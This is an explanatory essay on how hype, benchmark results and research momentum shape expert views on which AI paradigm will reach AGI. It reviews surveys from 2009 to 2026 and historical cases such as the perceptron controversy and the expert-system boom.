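# How hype, benchmark progress and momentum shape expert beliefs about which AI paradigm will reach AGI

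## What is an AI paradigm, and what signals do people judge one by?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody has built it yet, and people who follow the field closely disagree about which technical approach, or paradigm, will get there. A paradigm is a family of methods that share core assumptions about how to build intelligence. The leading one today is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers first train to predict text and then usually train further by other methods. Since no experiment can settle in advance whether a paradigm will lead to AGI, observers rely on indirect signs: what companies claim, how systems score on tests, and how fast a paradigm is producing results and attracting money and people.

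Two informed people can draw opposite conclusions from these signs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis says that the number of primes up to n is what one would expect if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error no larger than roughly the square root of n (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers over the code and announced the next day that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous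 problem*).

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived "or anything like that". A gifted mathematician had steered the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything similar. Marcus compared it to 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and little else followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

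The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and the blogger Jay Kruer (2026) both accept the proof and think that checkable answers made it possible, but they disagree about how far beyond mathematics such answers extend. If AI research itself is checkable enough, LLMs will lead to much stronger AI, whether or not the eventual AGI is still an LLM. If it isn't, Claude is an excellent tool for one unusual field. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* argues that AI research is checkable enough, because AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works, and they can measure that. Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* argues that checkable answers don't extend far beyond mathematics, because a theorem comes with an exact statement of what would count as success and most jobs do not.

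Chatbots from 2023 are a poor guide to this argument. Patel recounts that models then could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* that AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled within a year, mostly because AI now does so much of the research. But Genewein and colleagues write that models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, and that their parameters stay frozen after training, so they do not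 keep learning on the job as an employee would. Robots also lag. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil expects 2027 to bring AI that can make a robot fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### How new is a "new paradigm"?

People who say that AGI needs a new paradigm may mean very different things, because the word works at several levels of grain. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the landmarks on the way to today's LLMs:

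- 1950s: neural networks, webs of simple units whose connections change with training
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, which stacks those units in layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, with many layers and large amounts of data
- 2017: the transformer, the network design behind LLMs
- 2022: training from human feedback, which gave rise to chatbots
- 2024: reasoning at answer time, where the model works through intermediate steps before it replies

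Alexander reads the list as an evolutionary tree, in which two chatbots share a recent ancestor, while a chatbot and some other descendant of the 1967 perceptron share a distant one. On this view, the useful question is how recent AGI's common ancestor with LLMs will be.

| If AGI shares with LLMs only... | then the new paradigm replaces... |
|---|---|
| neural networks | deep learning and everything after it |
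| deep learning | the transformer and text prediction |
| the LLM itself | nothing: it adds a step like those of 2022 and 2024 |

Alexander discusses two sceptics, who hold different views about which paradigm will reach AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. There is less disagreement about the broader question of whether AGI will use neural networks. Alexander thinks it very likely will, because the human brain is a neural network and already has general intelligence. This is a good reason to think neural networks can be enough, but a weaker reason to think nothing else could reach AGI first.

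Even specialists find it hard to define a paradigm at the finest level. Genewein and colleagues describe the current one as training a large transformer to predict human-made data, fine-tuning it in several stages, freezing it, and then giving it extra computing time and tools when it answers. They report a fairly broad consensus that this approach will not reach human-level AGI as it stands. But they class most of the missing pieces, such as better memory and learning on the job, as "evolutions" of the paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. They count explicit learned models of the world as a possible shift, but treat those that form inside current systems as ordinary progress. So a researcher who says the current paradigm is insufficient and one who says no new paradigm is necessary may be planning the same experiments.

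Headlines blur the levels further. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on a survey in which 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling existing AI approaches would produce AGI. Scaling means giving a method more computing power, data or size without adding a new core idea. A researcher who expects an LLM with one extra ingredient to reach AGI could honestly answer "unlikely", and so could one who thinks deep learning is entirely the wrong approach.

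### The main candidates

Symbolic AI is the oldest candidate. Programmers write knowledge down as explicit facts and rules, and the machine derives conclusions by logic. It dates back to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) points out that sound formal reasoning guarantees its conclusions, so engineers still use it to verify chips and software, though it is much less fashionable than generative AI.

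In deep learning, engineers choose a network with many layers and a training goal, and the network learns patterns from large amounts of data. LLMs are the most prominent branch of deep learning. On their own, they offer what the AAAI panel calls plausible reasoning, which is often impressive but never guaranteed to be correct.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful actions or answers. Its best-known success is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. People who see it as a separate route to AGI hope that agents can learn from their own experience much of what LLMs learn from human writing. But reinforcement learning has become hard to separate from LLMs. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of LLM training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use more computing power than the original text prediction.

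A world model learns to predict how an environment will change, so that a system can evaluate an action before taking it. LeCun left Meta to build such models at a startup, AMI Labs, and considers LLMs a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that LLMs do well at code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information in the physical world is far harder to predict than language (凤凰网 [Phoenix], *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Proponents of embodied AI, a related school, go further and hold that intelligence emerges only when a body interacts with a real environment.

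Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic. Often the network generates possible solutions and the symbolic part checks them. The Riemann proof fits that description fairly well, since Marcus classes Lean as symbolic AI. People can count the proof as evidence for LLMs or for hybrids, depending on whether they consider Claude alone or the whole system around it.

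In whole brain emulation, scientists would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate its cells and connections on a computer. They could do this without designing an intelligent system themselves or having a theory of intelligence, but it would take scanning and modelling far beyond anything neuroscientists have managed with a human brain.

### Hype, benchmarks and momentum

Hype consists of claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention, money or support. Marcus complains that after the Riemann announcement, many people on social media assumed AI had solved the problem alone. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes guiding the work towards a promising analogy with a simpler case, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The claim that AI solved the problem alone is therefore hype, although Claude's actual contribution was substantial.

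Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it is made, so a hyped claim can still come true. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Anyone who promised back then that AI would solve one in 2026 would have had almost no evidence for it.

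A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, contains 164 short programming problems, and a model's answer passes if the code runs correctly on a set of tests. AAAI calls benchmarks proxies for ability and warns that success on them may not carry over to new domains. The Riemann hypothesis is not a benchmark in this sense, because it is a single problem with no scale of scores, but people had chosen it beforehand, as they would a good benchmark. Yudkowsky emphasizes this because, with earlier results, one could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Aaronson makes the opposite complaint about some sceptics, who name a test and then name another once AI passes it.

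Momentum is a paradigm's visible recent growth in results, money, people and attention. The clearest numbers are for computing power. Genewein and colleagues calculate yearly growth in "effective compute" by multiplying three factors: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years.

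Much of this growth shows momentum for deep learning in general rather than for LLMs in particular. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets would help almost any method that trains large neural networks, and the threefold gain from algorithms comes from image recognition, a field that deep learning transformed before the transformer existed. Alexander adds that a laboratory that found a better paradigm could quickly move its existing computing power to it. Rival approaches can also attract money. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI Labs' funding at 1.03 billion dollars.

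### When, by what route, and what to work on

Arguments about paradigms often conflate when AGI will arrive, which paradigm will reach it, and which paradigm deserves work now. Erdil's debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was mainly about when. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Someone could accept either estimate without having a view on how those systems will be designed.

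A person's forecast of when AGI will arrive can be largely independent of their view on which paradigm will reach it. Patel, for example, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, yet *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. These views are consistent if automated researchers find what is missing. Alexander argues that even someone who thinks LLMs will never be enough should not feel safe predicting a long wait, since the next paradigm might arrive soon.

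Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) separates accepting a theory from pursuing it. Laudan, a philosopher of science, argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue a younger rival that is solving problems faster. By the same reasoning, momentum, in the sense of fast recent progress, is a reason to work on an AI approach, and it can be a good reason even for someone who doubts that the approach will reach AGI.

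The same distinction applies to investments and career choices. An investor can back AMI Labs without thinking world models are more likely than LLMs to reach AGI, because a modest chance of a very large return, with fewer competitors, can justify the bet. Astral Codex Ten argues that the big laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with more computing power. A researcher may join one of those laboratories because the work there moves fast, while privately expecting a different paradigm to reach AGI.

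## Which paradigm have experts expected to reach AGI?

People often work on one approach while expecting another to reach AGI, so a field's publications are a poor guide to what its members believe. Surveys are more direct, but O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that most people who survey AI researchers want predictions, such as when AI will pass some threshold or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Only a few have also asked which methods will reach AGI, beginning in 2009, when deep learning was not yet the obvious favourite.

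### 2009 to 2013: a bit of everything

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build general intelligence. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a patent attorney. One question was which software paradigm the first AGIs would use. The single techniques listed in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* included neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory and a large store of knowledge hand-written by programmers. Participants could also choose an integrative design, which combines several paradigms.

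Most of the experts surveyed for *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) chose an integration of techniques. No single technique had strong support from more than a few participants, though probability theory had the most, according to the same researchers' magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). A few participants were very confident that robotics was the right path, and the rest thought AGI could probably be reached without it.

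The participants were also wary of concentrating funding on one approach. When the survey team asked them to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, most did not expect large benefits. Several preferred modest grants to many groups, and recalled that well-funded projects built on one paradigm had failed before, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Goertzel and colleagues took these doubts to be sincere, because the doubters would have received the money.

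Twenty-one people are too small a sample to support many conclusions about the field. The integrative option was also easy to choose, since people who thought AGI needed two ingredients could pick it even if they disagreed about which two. AI Impacts adds that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will come.

The next survey was larger. Between November 2012 and May 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contacted about 550 people and received 170 responses, which they describe in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They avoided the term AGI and wrote instead of "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many research approaches as they liked from a list of 17 options,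 to show which "might contribute the most" to it. These are some of the results:

| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| A method that is still completely unknown | 32.5% |
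| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

The shares for all 17 options add up to about 474 percent, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Cognitive science came first because many people thought it would help, but they didn't necessarily expect it to be the paradigm that reaches AGI. Today's LLMs combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, and 35 to 40 percent of respondents ticked each one. People who ticked all three would have come closest to describing what happened next, but the totals don't show how many did.

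The last row may not reflect a change of opinion. Probability theory was the most popular single technique at AGI-09, and four years later Bayesian nets, a way of representing probabilities, came last. But the two surveys reached different people, and Bayesian nets are only one of the many methods that "probability theory" covers.

The mix of respondents affected the result for whole brain emulation more than for any other approach. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two linked AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. Among those who responded, 46 percent of the AGI conference participants chose brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group therefore supplied about 33 of the 49 votes for it. That group was overrepresented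 because 65 percent of it responded, compared with 29 percent of the most-cited authors and 10 percent of the Greek association. About two-thirds of all responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on the other approaches, but with only 29 responses from the most-cited authors, they could have missed a fairly large difference.

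The researchers included the question partly to get people thinking about what machine intelligence requires before giving a date for it. They call the list an eclectic mix and attach little importance to the particular options. Respondents may not have read it very carefully. About 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven answered "never" when next asked in what year the chance of such a machine would reach 50 percent.

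Müller and Bostrom also checked whether people who favoured a particular approach expected a longer wait, and found no relevant correlation between approaches and dates. This is some evidence that experts see which approach will work and when it will work as separate questions, though a connection is hard to detect when everyone ticks five boxes on a list.

### 2022: what language researchers thought of scaling

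By 2022 large neural networks were the leading approach in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and researchers were arguing about how much scaling them up could achieve. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field that May and June, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They asked researchers what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed.

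Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with a series of statements. There was no neutral option, but respondents could call a question ill-posed or say they didn't know enough, and the published percentages exclude those answers. The target group was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group. The results cover only these 327, who made up about 5 percent of those eligible. At the end of each section, respondents also predicted what share of the target group would agree with each statement, in bands of 20 percentage points, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands.

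Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with the strong claim that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques", using all the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17 percent agreed, while respondents had predicted that 47 percent would. No other question in the survey had a larger gap between predicted and actual agreement.

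Guesswork may explain part of this gap, because people who have no idea tend to pick the middle band, which pulls the average towards 50. But it can't explain the results for scaling's rivals. Half of the respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 percent said the same of strong assumptions built in by experts, such as symbolic systems. The middle band was the right answer for both statements, but the average predictions were at least 12 points too low. So researchers did overestimate their field's enthusiasm for scaling.

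Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what the research community thought. One would expect this from momentum, since a larger model made news every few months, while researchers' doubts about it usually stayed private. In their survey, the most popular answer to where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from was better formulation of problems and tasks, with 33 percent, but respondents had expected it to be "hardware and data scaling". Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

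The scaling statement was about problems in NLP and did not mention AGI, so the 17 percent figure does not show how many respondents thought language models were on the road to AGI. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, using whatever definition of AGI they preferred. Many respondents evidently thought that scaling was making real progress but would not be enough.

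Seventy-two percent of them also said the field focused too much on scaling, and 88 percent said it focused too much on benchmark scores. These are opinions about what to work on, and even someone who expected scaling to succeed might have held them, because companies were already spending so much on it.

### 2025: the AAAI survey

The most widely quoted survey on the route to AGI comes from AAAI's 2025 report. In it, 76 percent of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and about 20 percent were students.

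Journalists made this result sound more precise than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 percent of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling large language models would lead to AGI. The survey's wording, "current AI approaches," does not single out LLMs. In early 2025 it might also have meant the newer practice of training models to reason by reinforcement learning, and respondents could have answered differently depending on whether they considered that a new idea.

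The 76 percent may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which chapters of the report to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on embodied AI. O'Donovan and colleagues, The Decoder and Live Science all give the total of 475 but not how many people answered the questions on AGI. If the proportion was similar, the 76 percent is a share of between about 150 and 260 people, who were presumably more interested in AGI than the other respondents.

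AAAI's questions on reasoning bear more directly on which paradigm would work. Respondents estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques that a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8 percent put it at half or more. This apparently strong support for neurosymbolic AI is hard to interpret because it is unclear what "half symbolic" means. For example, there is no agreed way to divide the credit for the Riemann proof between Claude and Lean in percentages. Respondents who put the share at half or more made up about a third of the full sample, which includes everyone who skipped the reasoning questions.

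RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84 percent of the survey's respondents thought neural networks alone would be insufficient for AGI. "Alone" is a strict condition, since a chatbot that uses a calculator is already more than a neural network. Some of the 84 percent may therefore expect AGI to look a lot like today's systems with better tools.

AAAI also asked its members about hype and reported the results in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Seventy-nine percent disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Ninety percent said the mismatch was hindering research in one of three ways: 74 percent said hype was driving the direction of research, 12 percent that theoretical work was suffering, and 4 percent that fewer students were interested in academic research.

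Only 36 percent of respondents, about 170 people, chose to answer these questions, and AAAI warns that they selected themselves. People who are annoyed by hype are more likely to answer questions about it. The wording also pushed answers in that direction, since "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" presupposes that it is. But even if everyone who skipped the questions thought hype had no effect on research, about 27 percent of the whole sample would still have said that it was driving the field's direction. This substantial minority reported that hype affects what their colleagues work on, which is not evidence that it has changed what those colleagues believe about AGI.

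### 2026: dates without a route

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a much larger survey, of 4,260 researchers, in March 2026, but they collected the answers in June and July 2024, before the recent advances. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed, and the rest took neither side. This result does not show which method researchers expected to reach AGI, and it shows very little about when they expected it. Among researchers who did not think AGI inevitable, 10 percent named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 2 percent of those who did think so. Perhaps people who see a lot of hype come to doubt AGI, or perhaps people who doubt AGI for other reasons are quicker to call a claim hype.

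The most ambitious recent effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025 and plans to run for three years. Each month the institute collects forecasts from over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events in general) and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the median can reflect changed minds and not just a new sample.

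"Expert" has a broad meaning here. The 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank staff. This mix is reasonable for questions about AI's effects on society, but it would be less suitable for a question about network architectures, because most economists have no particular insight into whether a transformer can learn continually.

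The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

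The year 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60 percent chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), reaching even odds some time between those years. The median also leaves out a lot of disagreement among experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all of LEAP's early questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

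The spring panel also considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results leaves out the answers. They could have been the best recent evidence on paradigms, since an expert who thinks LLMs lack some vital ability could have named it there. The panel also made its forecasts before the mathematical proofs of that autumn, so the forecasts can't show whether the proofs changed anyone's mind about LLMs.

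### Why the answers do not form a trend

The shift in these surveys from integrative designs in 2009 to cognitive science in 2013, and then to the rejection of scaling in 2022 and 2025, may not mean that experts changed their minds. A researcher who has always believed that AGI will be a large neural network with a symbolic system attached to check its work could have answered all of them consistently. At AGI-09 she would pick an integrative design. For Müller and Bostrom she would tick neural networks, datasets, hardware and logic-based systems. In 2022 she would disagree that scaling existing techniques will be enough, and in 2025 she would call AGI from scaling "unlikely". Her answers would look like growing disappointment with neural networks, although she had always expected them to be central to AGI.

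Müller and Bostrom asked what would contribute to AGI, whereas the later surveys were about whether scaling would be sufficient. Hardly any approach would be sufficient, even though nearly any serious one could contribute. The low support for scaling in 2022 and 2025 is therefore compatible with a widespread belief that deep learning will supply most of what AGI needs.

Definitions can matter as much as the choice of methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and described full automation once in terms of tasks and once in terms of occupations. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...*. Occupations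 consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the change of wording moved them 69 years apart, far more than the differences between most of the surveys that people compare. The NLP survey and O'Donovan's did not define AGI, so two respondents who agreed with the same statement may have had different machines in mind.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey by Grace and colleagues on other grounds. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as though they had special knowledge of the future, and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. This objection has some merit, but their own question about whether AGI is "inevitable" has similar problems. A researcher who gives AGI a 90 percent chance this century might agree, disagree or choose neither, so readers cannot infer a researcher's forecast from the answer.

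LEAP avoids some of these difficulties by using detailed definitions, but one of its early questions caused a dispute. The question described several scenarios for AI progress, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would later say that each one matched reality best. The institute first reported these predictions as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios, but the two can differ. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20 percent for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of happening. Readers objected, a blogger who writes as titotal published a full analysis of the error, and the institute revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

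If Michael and colleagues had mistaken predictions about other people for beliefs in the NLP survey, they would have reported 47 percent support for scaling instead of 17 percent. LEAP's spring question about AGI is sounder because respondents give a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of the panel will agree AGI has been reached. An expert who thinks people will keep raising their standard for AGI after each success should therefore give a later date for that agreement than for AGI itself.

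Different research communities would answer even the same question differently. In the NLP survey, 61 percent of respondents in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial way, compared with 31 percent in Europe. People who agreed with that statement were also more likely to believe in scaling. Americans made up 58 percent of the sample but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main society, the Association for Computational Linguistics, so support for scaling across the field may have been lower than 17 percent. However, industry researchers, who were less worried than academics about the influence of private companies, made up only 22 percent of the sample. The people who train the largest models are a small part of every survey here, and they may know things about those models that other respondents don't.

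Measuring a trend in beliefs about paradigms would require asking the same kinds of people the same question every few years. Each respondent could divide 100 percent probability among several possibilities, for example that the first AGI will be an LLM with minor additions, some other form of deep learning, a hybrid that relies heavily on symbolic methods, or something that does not use neural networks. Neither Müller and Bostrom's checklist nor the scaling questions of 2022 and 2025 let respondents divide probability this way.

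## Did momentum point to the right paradigm in the past?

There are no comparable surveys from before 2009 of which paradigm experts expected to reach AGI. Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, but Müller and Bostrom report that his questions were mainly about dates, industrial spin-offs and risks. One has to infer experts' beliefs before 2009, imperfectly, from what they funded, taught and worked on.

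No paradigm has reached AGI yet, so it is too early to say which one is right. A weaker test is whether the paradigm with momentum went on to produce the most capable and general AI systems of the next decade or two.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced that it was funding the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a neural network that would learn to classify images. Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. He showed the simulation 100 squares, each on the left or the right of its visual field, and it classified 97 of them correctly. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

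The sociologist Mikel Olazaran explains in his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), that the demonstration was much more modest than the headlines. The perceptron judged two images similar if they overlapped, so it could learn to tell left from right, but it could not have learned to tell squares from triangles of about the same size in the same random positions. Rosenblatt later compared the journalists to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although he had written in 1959 that the machine was capable of original ideas. By one later estimate, as many as a hundred groups took up his scheme.

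In the simplest kind of perceptron, many detectors each respond to part of an image, and an output unit multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the answer is yes. Training changes the weights after mistakes. Rosenblatt conjectured, correctly, that if some set of weights gives the right answers, training will find such a set in a finite number of steps.

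Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who favoured symbolic AI, studied what no set of weights could achieve. One example in their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, is the task of telling whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Take a figure in two pieces, so long that no detector can see both ends. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a change at the right end, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. Let the threshold be zero and the perceptron's total for the original figure be *s*. Suppose the left change adds *a* to the total and the right change adds *b*. Correct answers require:

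- *s* ≤ 0, because the original is not connected
- *s* + *a* > 0 and *s* + *b* > 0, because either change connects it
- *s* + *a* + *b* ≤ 0, because both changes together do not

These conditions contradict each other. The first two lines imply that *a* and *b* are both positive, so *s* + *a* + *b* must be above zero, and the perceptron will classify the last figure as connected. Minsky and Papert proved a similar limit for parity, which means telling whether the number of black points is odd or even. They added that ordinary computer programs could do both tasks easily.

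David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots, and readers could hardly tell apart the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons*, one connected and one not. More importantly, Block objected that the theorems covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, which Rosenblatt's group had always treated as a first step. Networks with more layers can overcome these limits. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about those networks, only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the approach to more layers would be sterile.

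Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own money and authority, rather than to the theorems. The timing supports him. His thesis dates the crisis in neural network research to about 1965, four years before the book. A group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966, and Bernard Widrow, another pioneer, applied his learning methods to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt continued his research until his death in 1971 but could not get money for a large machine.

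Minsky and Papert also had a stake in the outcome. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting funds. Symbolic AI was already getting most of the money. According to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of what two military funders, ARPA and the Air Force, spent on AI research between 1964 and 1974.

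Olazaran goes too far, however, when he says that technical superiority is only ever the result of winning a controversy. Researchers had a good technical reason to hesitate, because they had no adequate method for training networks with several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time, even with more money. It was reasonable to put less effort into neural networks in 1969, but the theorems gave no reason to think the whole approach would fail.

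The retreat from neural networks then became evidence for symbolic AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, wrote that the main remaining evidence for their approach was the absence of specific competing hypotheses. But competitors were scarce partly because they had lost their funding. Backpropagation, an effective method for training neural networks, became widely known only in 1986. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Cardon and colleagues note that versions of it date from 1970 and 1974, when hardly anyone was looking for such a method.

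### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, decides which rules to apply. Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, wrote the rules, tested the system on sample cases and went back to the specialists when it made a mistake. Mycin, an early example with about 600 rules, diagnosed blood infections. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the approach, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

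Expert systems had a commercial success that the perceptron never had, which the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). XCON, which configured customers' orders for the computer maker DEC, started with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system company in 1983, recalled that about one new company of this kind appeared each week.

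Governments also invested in AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project started in 1982, and its aims included computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded three companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless Washington invested heavily in expert systems. Britain and Europe started their own programmes, and in 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. Haigh writes that the initiative was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

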